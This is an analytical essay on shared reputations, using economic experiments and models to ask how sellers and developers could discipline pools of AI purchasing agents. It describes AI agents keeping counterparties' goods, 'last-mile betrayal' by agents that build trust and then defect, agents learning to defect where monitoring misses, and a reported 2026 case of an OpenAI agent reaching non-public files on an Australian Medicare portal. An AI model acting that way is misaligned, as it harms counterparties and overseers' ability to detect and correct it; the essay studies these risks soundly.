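People sometimes protect a shared reputation even when the simple rule predicts that they won't. Huck and Lünser (2007), in *Group Reputations*, had 144 students play a trust game in groups of four buyers and four sellers. A computer paired buyers with sellers at random in each of 30 rounds. If the buyer stayed out, the buyer got 20 pence and the seller got 15. If the buyer bought, the seller chose between high quality, which gave the buyer 30 pence and the seller 25, and low quality, which gave the buyer 5 and the seller 50.

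Six groups played under each of three conditions. In the first, everyone saw how many of the four pairings in each round had led to no sale, low quality or high quality, but not which sellers were responsible. In the other two, buyers saw only the results of their own purchases, and sellers had labels in only one of them.

| What buyers saw | Buyers who bought | Sales of high quality | Pairings that led to a high-quality sale |
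|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the whole group, no labels | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| Own results, with sellers' labels | 31% | 59% | 19% |
| Own results, no labels | 21% | 19% | 5% |

Delivering high quality costs a seller 25 pence. A seller who cheats a buyer gets 35 pence more than one with no buyer, so a lost sale costs at most 35 pence. If one bad delivery loses the group a single sale, each seller's expected share of the loss is less than 9 pence, so a selfish seller should cheat. Yet sellers who shared a reputation delivered high quality about twice as often as sellers who had none.

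The near tie with labelled sellers is less impressive because buyers who saw group results learned about four pairings per round, while buyers who saw labels learned about one at most. Huck and Lünser mention that trade does even better when every buyer can see every seller's complete history. Even with group results, fewer than one in five pairings produced a high-quality sale.

One of the six groups with a shared reputation also failed completely. No one bought anything in the first two rounds. Two buyers tried in the third, and both got low quality. There was one good sale in the fourth round, but demand stayed close to zero after that. With so few customers, sellers had little to gain from improving the group's reputation. Only 9% of sales in that group were of high quality, compared with 46% to 52% in the other five. Buyers in those five were more willing to buy than buyers who could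 identify sellers, especially in the first half of the game. Huck and Lünser call this a "leap of faith", because buyers have to trust the group before its sellers have a reputation worth protecting.

Four sellers is also a very small pool. Huck and Lünser report in the published version, *Group reputations* (2009), that trust broke down in larger groups. Discipline among the members may help. Kimbrough and Rubin (2015) found in *Sustaining Group Reputation* that the mere threat of punishment within the group discouraged bad behaviour, and both Masuda's model and Jean Tirole's theory of collective reputation rely on insiders treating good and bad members differently. Without that, a shared reputation works only if something else makes one member's act count for more than 1/N.

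### When one defector discredits the rest

If the hotel's agent keeps a seller's goods, the seller may conclude that the developer's other agents would do the same, rather than just slightly lowering its estimate of the developer's average. Healy (2007), in *Group Reputations, Stereotypes, and Cooperation in a Repeated Labor Market*, shows that such stereotyping can keep selfish people cooperating.

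In the basic model, firms offer a high or a low wage, and workers respond with high or low effort. Reciprocal workers always repay a high wage with high effort. Selfish workers prefer low effort, but they can imitate reciprocal workers to keep wages high. Firms can't tell the two types apart, so they offer the high wage as long as they think the chance of getting a reciprocal worker is at least p*.

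Suppose firms start by putting that chance at p₁, and then one of the n workers shirks. The firms now know that one worker is selfish. If they learn nothing from this about the others, their estimate falls to

p₁(n − 1)/n.

With nine workers, a single act of shirking lowers an estimate of 50% to 44%. That is still above p*, which is 15.5% in Healy's worked example, so firms keep paying high wages and the shirker loses nothing. Shirking once brings the estimate below p* only if the estimate started between 15.5% and 17.4%. With 1,000 workers that range would almost disappear, so in this version the group's reputation is diluted as before.

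Now suppose firms believe that workers resemble one another, with a correlation of γ between their types. After one worker shirks, the estimate falls to

(1 − γ)p₁(n − 1)/n.

If γ is two thirds, the estimate of 50% falls to just under 15%. Wages drop for everyone, including the shirker, so a selfish worker does better to keep up the pretence. This now works for starting estimates from 15.5% to 52.4%. With 1,000 workers, the range would still reach about 46.5%, because the factor 1 − γ doesn't depend on group size. Sellers may have more reason than Healy's firms to expect similarity, since many agents run on the same model, although how similar those agents are is an empirical question.

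This deterrent works less well for a group with an excellent reputation. If firms start out 80% confident, one act of shirking only lowers their estimate to 24%, which is still above p*, so the first shirker goes unpunished. This problem doesn't arise when firms can identify the workers, because they stop trusting a shirker however highly they thought of it before.

Healy tested the theory on students at Caltech, in markets with six firms and nine workers. Firms chose wages in steps of 5, and workers chose an effort level from 1 to 10. If everyone were selfish and expected others to be, firms would pay 30 and workers would choose 1. When the payoffs made trust relatively easy, wages before the final period averaged about 69 and effort averaged 4.9. In the final period, with no future wages to protect, 13 of 18 workers chose the minimum effort. Fair-mindedness alone would have sustained effort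 through the final period, so some workers had probably been protecting a reputation.

These figures combine anonymous markets with one in which firms could identify workers. Wages and effort were higher in that market, but it was a single session and Healy paid those students at a higher rate, so identification may not explain the difference.

The payoffs strongly affected workers' effort. When Healy tripled the cost of effort and made high wages riskier for firms, workers chose the minimum effort in 102 of 169 cases, even though everyone could see who had done what. One group played six periods under these terms and then six anonymous periods under the easier ones, and its minimum-effort choices fell from 23 of 35 to 10 of 36. Healy calculated that under the harsher terms, high wages made sense only if firms believed at least 86% of workers were reciprocal, compared with 15.5% under the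 easier terms.

Accidents also make the theory harder to apply to a large pool of AI agents. Healy's reciprocal workers never shirk by mistake, so one failure proves that a worker is selfish. But if each attempt at high effort failed 1% of the time, six workers making 66 attempts over 11 periods would have a nearly even chance of at least one failure. A pool of 1,000 well-behaved agents would produce about ten failures in every round, so sellers who demanded deposits from the whole pool after a single complaint would end up demanding them permanently.

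Sellers would have to tolerate some failures, and an agent that kept goods on purpose could go unnoticed among the accidental failures. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky derived a general limit on cooperation under this sort of noise. If sellers instead cut off the pool, 999 agents would be punished for something that none of them did or could have prevented.

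## Does the problem disappear if the developer decides how all its agents behave?

When one agent in a pool of 1,000 refuses to help, nearly all of the resulting loss of 3 falls on the other 999. A developer that decides for all 1,000 agents and cares about their total payoff bears the whole loss. That loss is more than the 1 that the refusal saves, so the developer has no reason to let any agent refuse.

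Nor does it gain by having all of them refuse. If N agents refuse for one round, they save Nc. Counterparties then see that nobody in the pool helped and refuse in turn, so the agents lose Nb in the next round. N cancels out, and helping is the better policy whenever

b > c.

When the developer decides for all its agents, the size of the pool no longer matters, although it made cooperation unsustainable when each agent decided for itself. Timing matters because refusing to help avoids c now but loses b one round later. If the developer weights the next round by the discount factor δ, helping is the better choice when δb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be above one third.

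This calculation treats a company as a single player that expects to stay in business and bears all of its agents' gains and losses. Economists have long made similar assumptions about firms with a brand to protect.

### Brands and one-time customers

A restaurant chain can have a reason to serve good hamburgers even to travellers who may never return and can't go to court over the taste. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when firms have such a reason. In their model, customers can't judge quality before they buy, but they know which firm they bought from and they tell one another. A firm that sells shoddy goods as good ones profits for one period, then loses every customer who would pay for quality.

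Losing customers hurts a firm only if they were profitable. Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost of good quality, so an honest firm makes no profit on future sales and gains more by cheating. Customers must therefore pay a premium over that cost to keep the firm honest. Suppose cheating saves s per unit, the firm sells the same amount either way, and the interest rate is r. Klein and Leffler's condition then reduces to the premium per unit being greater than rs. If cheating saves 10 per unit, the premium must exceed 0.50 at an interest rate of 5%, and 2 at a rate of 20%.

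In the same way, a seller that has never met the hotel's agent can refuse to hold stock for it because of what other sellers report about the developer. But this threat deters the developer only if it has profitable business to lose. If a price war pushed its fees down to its running costs, a bad reputation would not reduce its profit. Klein and Leffler add that equipment a firm can't resell works as a kind of collateral, since the firm recovers the cost only by staying in business. Money spent on training a model would count too, if the developer can recover it only from future customers.

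Sellers must also be able to tell developers apart. If they lumped four equally large developers together as "AI agents", a developer would save 1 and lose 0.75 by refusing, so the problem of the shared name would recur among developers.

### What an average can reveal

A group average is a good way to find out about a policy. Suppose sellers pool reports on 10,000 meetings with a developer's agents, which helped in 95% of them. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that percentage) is

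√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or about 0.2 percentage points. It would be larger if some failures hit many agents at once. If the developer made its agents slightly less helpful, so that they helped 94% of the time, the fall of one point would be more than four times the standard error. No seller could detect that change from one agent's record, because ten meetings give a standard error of about 7 points.

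An average is a poor way to find a rogue agent. If one agent in 1,000 starts refusing everybody, the average falls from 95% to 94.9%, which is less than half a standard error. Sellers would need more than 200,000 reports for the drop to reach two standard errors. The agent's own record would reveal the change almost immediately, since an agent that helps 95% of the time has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of refusing three requests in a row.

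The developer's incentives also depend on how sellers respond to the average. If they respond in exact proportion, the developer still loses 3 from every refusal. But if they react only to a fall of at least two standard errors, the developer could let four agents in 1,000 refuse everybody without consequences. It would presumably choose the four whose refusals were worth the most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger called "last-mile betrayal", in which a single agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. An average that counts every meeting equally gives little protection against either danger.

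Pooling gives small operators a reputation they couldn't build alone. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, find that a shared brand can motivate producers to invest in quality even if each sells too little to become known, because buyers get more information about past quality. It also tempts those producers to free-ride. A small deployer whose agents complete 50 purchases a year is in a similar position.

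### The temptation to exploit a good name

If sellers judge the developer by a long record, they will be slow to notice that its agents have changed. If they use the average of the last T rounds, a refusal costs the developer

(b/T)(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

A perfectly patient developer still loses b by refusing. But a developer with δ = 0.9 loses 2.7 if sellers look back one round, 1.8 if they look back ten and only 0.5 if they look back 50. Refusing saves the developer 1, so in the last case it does better to refuse. Sellers who want to discipline an impatient developer should therefore give more weight to recent conduct, even though this leaves them with fewer reports and a larger standard error.

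Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, study a related temptation. Two drivers, Adam and Brian, work for a limousine company, which randomly assigns one of them to each day's customer. Either driver may be incompetent. Only a competent driver can provide a good ride, and only by making an effort he would rather avoid. Customers see the reviews from the last two days and pay in advance what they expect the ride to be worth. The company can publish the reviews with or without the drivers' names.

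If reviews name the driver and Adam got a good one yesterday, tomorrow's customer will know he is competent whatever he does today. Effort today can help him only from the day after tomorrow, when yesterday's review has dropped out. Without names, yesterday's review shows only that at least one of the two drivers is competent, so effort today can still help Adam tomorrow. Suppose 80% of drivers are competent and effort succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that tomorrow's driver is competent is then 94% if today's review is also good and 71% if it is bad.

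But anonymous drivers can also free-ride, because Adam shares the benefit of his effort with Brian, and Brian's good reviews partly make up for Adam's bad ones. Neeman and colleagues' formulas show which effect is larger. The table gives the highest cost of effort at which competent drivers will always make the effort, if a good ride is worth $100 and δ is 0.9.

| Share of drivers who are competent | Reviews with names | Reviews without names |
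|---|---|---|
| 80% | $13 | $17 |
| 20% | $18 | $11 |

The shared brand does better when customers already think well of the drivers, because that is when a driver working under his own name is most tempted to slack off. When customers expect little, building a reputation matters more, and free-riding on the shared brand does more damage. The pattern reverses if effort guarantees a good ride and drivers who make no effort sometimes provide one by luck. A bad review of a named driver then proves he is incompetent and leaves him little reputation to protect, so the shared brand helps most when expectations are low.

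Neeman and colleagues also find that the advantage of sharing a reputation shrinks as more firms join, because each has more others to rely on. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect sharing to help much when 1,000 agents decide separately. A developer that decides for all of them is more like Adam with his name on the reviews. It can't free-ride on anyone, but after a run of good conduct it may be tempted to rely on its reputation and make less effort.

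Cabral (2016), in *Living Up to Expectations*, predicts that firms with good reputations will try harder. This prediction depends on the assumption that customers punish disappointment more than they reward a pleasant surprise. A firm with a high reputation then has a lot to lose by falling short, so it spends more on keeping its reputation up, although above a certain level it lets the reputation slip back. To support this assumption, Cabral cites experiments on how people weigh losses and gains. It is less clear that automated sellers would react the same way, since their software could just as well compute a plain average.

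A good name also attracts business, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this increases both the value of staying honest and the amount an agent can take by cheating. In the developer's case the two cancel only while the pool stays the same size. If the developer has N agents now and expects to have N′ in the next round, helping pays when

δb(N′/N) > c.

With δ = 0.9, the developer gains by exploiting its reputation if it expects to lose more than about 63% of its agents' business. A growing developer has more reason to keep its agents cooperating, just as growing firms need a smaller price premium in Klein and Leffler's model.

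The problem is worse still if customers know exactly when a firm will close. Klein and Leffler explain that the firm has no future sales to protect in its last period, so customers won't pay for quality then. The firm therefore has nothing to protect in the period before, and so on back to the start. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, the price premium can still sustain quality. Retiring a model on an announced date need not cause this unravelling, as long as sellers carry their opinion of the developer over to its next model. The danger is greater with a developer that is about to run out of money or leave the business.

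### Who pays the developer and who bears the harm

The argument so far assumes that the developer receives all of its agents' gains and bears all of their losses. In practice, the hotel pays the developer, while the sellers bear the harm. The sellers' losses affect the developer only indirectly. Sellers demand deposits from agents with the developer's name, which makes the hotel's purchases more expensive, so the hotel pays less for its agent or switches to another.

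Some of the loss can disappear on the way. Suppose a fraction x of sellers act on the developer's name, and the hotel attributes a fraction y of the resulting costs to its agent. (It may blame the rest on market conditions.) The hotel notices the full value of the fallbacks that its agent keeps. If the developer's fees rise and fall with what the hotel thinks the agent is worth, then without discounting the developer prefers agents that help when

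xy > c/b.

If half the sellers respond and the hotel traces half the cost, xy is 0.25, which is below one third, so the developer earns more from agents that keep the goods. The size of its fee makes no difference, as long as the developer takes the same share of the gains and the losses.

Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers in the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), because the language models acting as buyers didn't punish dishonesty. Counterparties like these would make x very small.

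Share prices offer some evidence of how much a company loses when it harms others. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) studied penalties that British regulators imposed on listed firms between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally announced a case only after they had finished investigating and set the fine, so investors learned of the case and the fine at the same time. Armour and colleagues narrowed 83 cases to 40 by excluding those where the news had leaked, other news interfered or the cost of compensation was unclear. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it occurred only where firms had harmed their own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, as in money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

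Environmental violations show a similar pattern. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, found that share prices fell after violations came to light, but found no significant reputational penalty in data from the 1980s and 1990s or in newer data.

The hotel's sellers fall between the two groups. They supply the hotel, so it has reason to worry about their opinion, but they are outsiders to the developer. Unlike most victims of money laundering or pollution, though, they can raise costs for the developer's customers. If they can't, the developer has little to fear from the market. Armour and colleagues argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to a firm's own customers or investors.

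### When customers want an exploitative agent

Customers may even prefer an agent that treats others badly. If sellers must hold stock for everyone, or can't see the developer's name, the hotel gains 1 whenever its agent keeps the goods, and faces no penalty later. A developer competing for the hotel's business would then have to offer such an agent or lose the sale.

Even where sellers do respond, each customer would want an exception for itself. Any one of the 1,000 principals would pay up to 0.997 for an agent that refuses to help while the others keep helping, because the principal would save 1 and bear only 0.003 of the damage. Selling that exception would lower the combined value of the other agents by 2.997. A developer whose fees reflected the whole loss would reject the offer. A developer whose fees reflected less than a third of it would accept, and would have the same reason to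 accept the next offer.

Putting one company in charge can make behavior better or worse. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, model firms that care about both profit and ethics, and whose buyers see only the average conduct of all n firms. If buyers value good conduct, each firm receives only 1/n of the reward for its own good conduct, and firms behave worse as n grows. A monopolist receives the full reward. If buyers prefer bad conduct, the monopolist receives the full reward for that too, so it behaves worse than firms in a market with many firms.

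A developer that sets one policy for all its agents is in the same position as the monopolist. If the hotels that pay the developer want hard bargaining and don't bear the consequences, the developer has more to gain by complying than any single agent in a pool would.

### Deployers who change the policy

The developer may not have final control over how its agents behave, because a purchasing service that deploys them could tell them never to give up a fallback. In the markets simulated in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, the goals given to the sellers considerably affected what buyers earned.

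Suppose a deployer runs k of the N agents that share the developer's name. If all k refuse for a round, the deployer saves kc. The pool's average falls by k/N, so its own agents lose kb × k/N. Protecting the name is worthwhile for the deployer only if

k/N > c/b.

With the usual parameter values, a deployer gains from having its agents cooperate only if it runs more than a third of all the developer's agents. At most two deployers can be that large, and the others do better by free-riding.

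Franchises have the same problem. In 2014 an undercover report revealed poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne. The company tried to blame the outlets, but German customers blamed Burger King. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) cites this case in support of a model with one global player, such as a franchisor, and a local player in each of n markets. A good product takes effort from both. Customers see only the total number of good reports across all markets, and some reports are wrong. If the total is too low, customers may abandon the brand permanently, so even players who always make an effort can lose their customers through bad luck.

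Pooling the reports makes the global player easier to discipline, because customers can judge its effort more accurately and seldom punish it by mistake. But it makes local players harder to discipline, because low effort by any one of them is harder to detect. Suppose the product sells for 1, effort costs 0.4 in total, and a tenth of reports are wrong in either direction. With separate brands and sufficiently patient players, mistaken punishment costs an average of 0.05 per period in each market. With a shared brand of the best size and extremely patient players, the loss approaches 0.015 if local players bear 30% of the cost of effort, and zero if the global player bears all of it.

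To get this benefit, local players must receive a larger share of the revenue than of the costs, so that they have more to lose if the brand collapses. If revenue is proportional to costs, separate brands do better. Nocke and Strausz also find that, for any given degree of patience, a shared brand can sustain effort only up to a certain size. A developer that wants deployers to protect its name may therefore have to leave them more of the profit or let fewer of them use the name.

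Even if no deployer interferes, a company that decides to deal fairly can't be sure that all its agents will. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "specification-execution gap" for cases where a principal has committed to fair dealing but the agent interprets the commitment differently while running. The same can happen with a developer's own policy. The developer has good reason to stop an agent that departs from the policy and keeps a seller's goods, but it must first find out which of its 1,000 agents is responsible.

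## Can a developer discipline agents whose records outsiders cannot see?

A seller can't tell which of the developer's 1,000 agents kept its goods, but the developer may be able to. If the seller sends in the order number, the developer can search its logs for the agent that placed the order. The developer could then judge each agent by its own conduct, even though outsiders would still judge the whole pool. Whether that keeps the agents cooperating depends on how much the developer sees and whether it has reason to act.

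### Groups whose members judge one another

In Masuda's model, donors judge recipients from their own group by personal reputation and recipients from other groups by group reputation. There are infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. Each round of the donation game pairs a random donor with a random recipient, and the two belong to the same group with probability r_in.

Observers then update the reputations. They may apply a different norm in each of three situations:

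| Who judges | What they judge | Whose reputation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the donor's group | How the donor treated a fellow member | The donor's own |
| Members of the donor's group | How the donor treated an outsider | The donor's own |
| Outsiders | How the donor treated a member of another group | The donor's whole group |

A norm determines whether a donor is judged good or bad for helping or refusing a good or bad recipient, so there are 16 possible norms for each situation and 4,096 combinations across the three situations. Donors can base their choice on the recipient's label and on whether the recipient is a member or an outsider, which gives 16 ways of acting. Masuda checked all 65,536 pairings of a way of acting with a combination of norms, assuming that observers occasionally assign the wrong label.

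In 588 of these pairs, players earn a positive payoff and no single player can gain by acting differently. All 588 require the same condition:

b × r_in > c.

One player can't change the reputation of an infinitely large group, so outsiders treat a defector as they treat its fellow members. Only the fellow members lower their opinion of it, and they are the donors in a fraction r_in of its meetings. A player that never helps therefore saves c and loses b × r_in, which leaves it worse off only if b × r_in is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of meetings must take place inside the group. The condition is the same for a player that refuses to help only outsiders, because it saves c less often but its fellow members also consider it bad less often, in the same proportion.

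Eighteen of the pairs lead to full cooperation, both within and between groups. In all of them, members judge one another by simple standing, stern judging or shunning, and also apply one of these norms to how members treat outsiders. They have to penalise a member for refusing to cooperate with an outsider, even though the refusal did them no direct harm. Masuda explains that the refusal would harm the group's reputation. Outsiders must judge groups by simple standing or stern judging.

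If outsiders judge groups by image scoring instead, members help outsiders only half the time. A donor that meets someone from a good group helps, which makes its own group good. A donor that meets someone from a bad group refuses, which makes its own group bad. Each group thus takes over the label of the group it last dealt with. If g is the share of good groups and ε is the chance of a wrong label, then in the long run

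g = g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε,

and the only solution is g = ½, however rare the errors are. Under simple standing or stern judging, a group that refuses a bad group stays good, so nearly all groups are good at any time. This matters for sellers who rate developers by the plain percentage of favours their agents do. Such a rating is a form of image scoring, and it falls when a developer's agents refuse to help known cheats.

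Masuda also tested whether a whole group could gain by acting differently. With the fully cooperative pairs, a group can't gain this way as long as b > c, and the same condition applies to a developer that sets one policy for all its agents. In total, 270 pairs pass this test and maintain full cooperation within the group. In 240 of them, members always help one another and never help outsiders, and no one in the group objects. A developer that disciplined its agents for harming its own customers, but not for harming sellers, would produce a similar pattern. When Masuda required observers to use the same norm in all three situations, only full cooperation survived.

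The hotel's agent never needs a favour from the developer's other agents, so r_in is zero. The condition b × r_in > c then fails for any b, and the model predicts no cooperation. Masuda points out that r_in is the probability that a donor sees the recipient's personal reputation, so it plays the same role as visibility, q. Group reputation therefore doesn't allow cooperation in larger populations than individual records would. The one exception Masuda sees to the condition is when competition eliminates groups with defectors faster than new defectors appear. That seems unlikely with a handful of large developers.

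The developer could take over the role of the fellow members. This is an extension of Masuda's model and not a result that Masuda derived. Suppose defecting raises an agent's chance of being flagged by a, the attribution probability, and a flagged agent or its principal loses S. Defection then doesn't pay if

a × S > c.

If a is 0.05 and c is 1, S must be more than 20. The extension also changes the punisher's incentives. A fellow member who refuses to help a defector saves the cost of helping, but a developer that suspends an agent may lose a paying customer.

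### Dismissal by the firm

Car buyers don't know who built their car, yet brands matter a great deal in the car market. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, uses this example to ask why individual workers would protect a company's name. Collective reputations matter only when people observe individuals imperfectly, because workers would have no reason to protect the name if nobody observed what they had done, and buyers would have no use for it if they could see exactly what each worker had done.

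Tirole distinguishes two ways that imperfect observation can discipline a member of a group. In direct exclusion, a trading partner who happens to know about the member's past offers it worse terms. In delegated exclusion, outsiders respond only to the group's average, and the group expels members it has caught misbehaving. For example, car workers keep up quality because the manufacturer might fire them. Sellers who know only a developer's name also have to rely on delegated exclusion.

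The mathematics is simplest for direct exclusion. In each round a member meets a new partner. It earns B if the partner trusts it and B₀ if not, and cheating adds G in either case. If the member has ever cheated, each partner finds out with probability x. Further cheating doesn't raise x, so a member that gains by cheating once also gains by continuing. It then collects G in every round and, from the next round on, loses an average of x(B − B₀). Honesty is the better choice if

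x > G / [δ(B − B₀)].

The discount factor δ here also allows for the chance that the member leaves the group. In the hotel's case, cheating gains 1 and trust is worth 3, so with δ = 0.9 partners must discover cheating at least 37% of the time. This is slightly above Nowak and Sigmund's threshold of one third because the loss comes a round later.

In Tirole's version for firms, the workers share the revenue, customers pay a price based on average quality, and the firm dismisses any worker it has evidence against. Because dismissal is permanent, while under direct exclusion each new partner has to detect the cheating again, a firm can deter cheating with a lower chance of detection. But a dismissed worker loses only a share of the income from the firm's good reputation. If the firm has a bad reputation, its prices are low and its workers have little to lose by shirking.

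The same people can therefore end up in a trusted group or a distrusted one. Suppose 30% of members are always honest, 10% always cheat, and 60% are opportunists who do whatever benefits them most. Each partner discovers a member's past cheating half the time, and new members replace 5% of the group each round. A member with no known offence then has a 94% chance of being honest if the opportunists behave honestly, but a 45% chance if they cheat. A partner who wants to be 80% sure will trust such a member only if the opportunists behave honestly.

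Trust and distrust both sustain themselves. Opportunists have reason to keep a clean record when partners trust those who have one. If partners distrust everyone, a clean record brings no benefit, so opportunists cheat, which justifies the distrust. A developer with a poor reputation would have the same problem, because a deployer loses little when it loses access to agents that sellers already distrust.

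*Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) models producers who decide whether to invest in quality. Inspectors or certifiers identify some of the good products, and buyers judge the rest by the producer's group. Unlike models of collective reputation with two outcomes, this one has only one equilibrium, so a group can't get stuck in distrust merely because people expect low quality from it.

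### How long does a bad name last?

Tirole also shows how one bad period could ruin a group permanently. In the example above, suppose that cheating becomes irresistible for a single round and all the opportunists cheat. Conditions then return to normal, but these members now have an offence on their records. They keep cheating because further offences can't make their records any worse.

New members arrive with clean records, but partners can't tell them from old members whose cheating they haven't discovered. Even if every opportunist among the newcomers behaved honestly, it would take more than 18 rounds before partners were again 80% sure of a member with no known offence. An opportunist that cheats through those 18 rounds gains 8.5 in discounted terms and gives up at most 2.3 in later income, so it cheats. This leaves the next newcomers in the same position, and trust never returns.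 A one-round crackdown doesn't help, because partners are still suspicious when it ends.

A 2008 food scandal in China partly tests this theory. Milk suppliers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk look richer in protein. According to *Mistrust and Long-term Impacts of Quality Shock* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), it harmed an estimated 300,000 infants and killed six. Government inspectors found melamine in the products of 51 firms.

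Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, measured how contamination affected Chinese dairy exports. The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national industry trend. The spillover onto firms whose products weren't contaminated was an estimated 64% of the direct effect. Firms cleared by government inspectors did no better than uninspected firms. The spillover was smaller in countries where people knew more about who was involved, and new exporters were more vulnerable than established ones.

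These results support Tirole's claim that innocent members, especially new ones, inherit a group's bad reputation, but they don't confirm his explanation of why it lasts. In Tirole's model, distrust persists because new members do cheat. But Sun and colleagues report that no melamine turned up in Chinese dairy products after 2008, and consumers in China apparently remained suspicious. By 2020, the value of dairy imports had risen 156% relative to other imports, although foreign products cost at least 40% more than domestic brands. Other changes over those 12 years may explain part of the rise. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a group can behave well for a decade without recovering its reputation.

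How well a reputation recovers may depend on whether people trust the authorities. Sun and colleagues contrast the dairy firms with Volkswagen, which had regained market share in the United States by 2017, two years after its diesel emissions scandal. They suggest that reputations recover more easily in countries with strict regulators.

A developer can withdraw a model and move all its agents to a new one, a remedy that dairy firms and car makers lack. This is much like the remedy Tirole mentions, in which a disgraced firm could recover by dismissing its entire workforce, including honest workers, if it could afford to. The developer would still have to convince sellers that the new model behaves better, and the dairy firms with clean inspection reports failed to convince their customers of something similar.

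### Towns that answered for their merchants

Medieval merchants traded on credit with strangers from distant towns, although no state could enforce their contracts. Greif (2002) attributes this to what he calls the community responsibility system, under which any merchant from a town could be held liable for the debts of any other merchant from that town.

Suppose a merchant from one town buys cloth on credit in another and never pays. The seller complains to the local court, which asks the court in the buyer's town for payment. If that court refuses, the seller's court can seize the goods of any merchant from the buyer's town who comes to trade. The buyer's town must then either collect from the debtor or lose trade. Collecting from the debtor makes him bear the whole loss instead of a small share of it.

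The seller needs to know only which town the buyer comes from, but the town must be able to find the buyer. According to *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, communities of merchants developed ways for strangers to prove who they were. Their courts favoured local people but still punished members who cheated outsiders, because the whole community's reputation was at stake.

Sellers and developers could copy this arrangement. If the hotel's agent keeps a seller's goods, the seller could claim its loss of 3 from the developer. The developer would look up the order and charge the hotel, without anyone having to publish the agent's record. The hotel would lose 3 to save 1, and the other 999 agents would lose nothing. If the developer refused to pay, sellers could demand deposits from all its agents.

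The medieval system lasted for centuries in some places, but in the late thirteenth century towns and rulers began to replace it with individual legal responsibility. Greif argues that the system encouraged trade, and that the growth of trade then weakened it. In *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions*, Greif (1997) links the change to larger communities, greater differences among their members and more movement between towns. It is harder to establish who belongs in a big town with many newcomers, and a rich merchant with a good reputation has less reason to answer for people he doesn't know.

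Successful developers may run into the same problem. As more deployers use a developer's models, the deployers will differ more from one another, and a large one with a careful record may prefer that sellers judge it separately. A shared reputation can still work in a large group if monitoring keeps up with the group's size. *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation* models firms that share a reputation and observe one another's efforts. The best group size is larger when each firm can observe more of the others, or when customers have more accurate information about quality.

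### What would punish an AI agent?

An AI agent has no income of its own to lose, whereas the medieval debtor lost money and Tirole's shirking worker lost a job. The agent's training might make it avoid actions that lead to suspension, but sellers can't count on that. If it acts purely in the hotel's interest, only sanctions that harm the hotel can deter it.

Suspending the agent hardly affects the hotel if the hotel can start another one on the same model a minute later. The sanction matters only if it applies to something the hotel can't replace so easily, such as its account with the developer or a deposit it has paid.

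Retraining changes what the agents do instead of giving anyone a reason to behave. It is the natural response if the agent kept the goods because of a flaw in the model, which punishing the hotel wouldn't fix. It also affects every agent on the model, so the developer doesn't need to identify each culprit, although it needs enough examples of the bad conduct to train against. But a deployer can still instruct its agents to keep fallbacks. And if training penalises only the defections monitoring caught, the agents may learn to defect in ways that monitoring misses.

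Cutting off a deployer comes closest to Tirole's dismissal, since the deployer may lose a business built on the developer's model. But the developer may not want to do it. Suppose a deployer runs 100 of the 1,000 agents and has them refuse to help anyone. If counterparties help in proportion to the pool's average, they help all 1,000 agents 90% of the time. The agents receive 2,700 per round, and the 900 that help others spend 900, which leaves 1,800. If the developer cuts the deployer off, the other 900 agents earn 2 each, for the same total of 1,800.

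The totals match for any number k of refusing agents, because the pool earns (b − c)(N − k) in both cases. A developer that takes a fixed share of its agents' earnings therefore gains nothing by expelling the deployer. If it bears only part of the damage to its reputation, as is likely, it does better to keep the deployer. The total would be 2,000 if the 100 agents cooperated, so the developer would like deployers to believe its threat of expulsion, but it has little reason to expel anyone.

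Tirole's firm escapes this difficulty because it can replace a dismissed worker immediately and at no cost. A developer with a waiting list of deployers is in a similar position, so it can be strict. Other developers would have to think further ahead and accept a loss on one deployer to deter the rest. Their threats will be least credible against the largest deployers, which bring in the most revenue.

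### Who checks the developer?

Sellers can't see whether the developer is watching its agents or punishing the ones it catches. They also depend on the developer to tell them about harm they haven't noticed, and an incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long that disclosure can take. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching healthcare costs got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files.

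Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs after a different incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

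OpenAI took about eight of those twelve weeks to notice the breach and about four more to tell the victim. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. The agent had apparently been working for OpenAI itself, so the company didn't need a customer's logs to find out what had happened. Even so, the two sides' accounts differed. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that Albanese accused the agent of writing files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account didn't confirm. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

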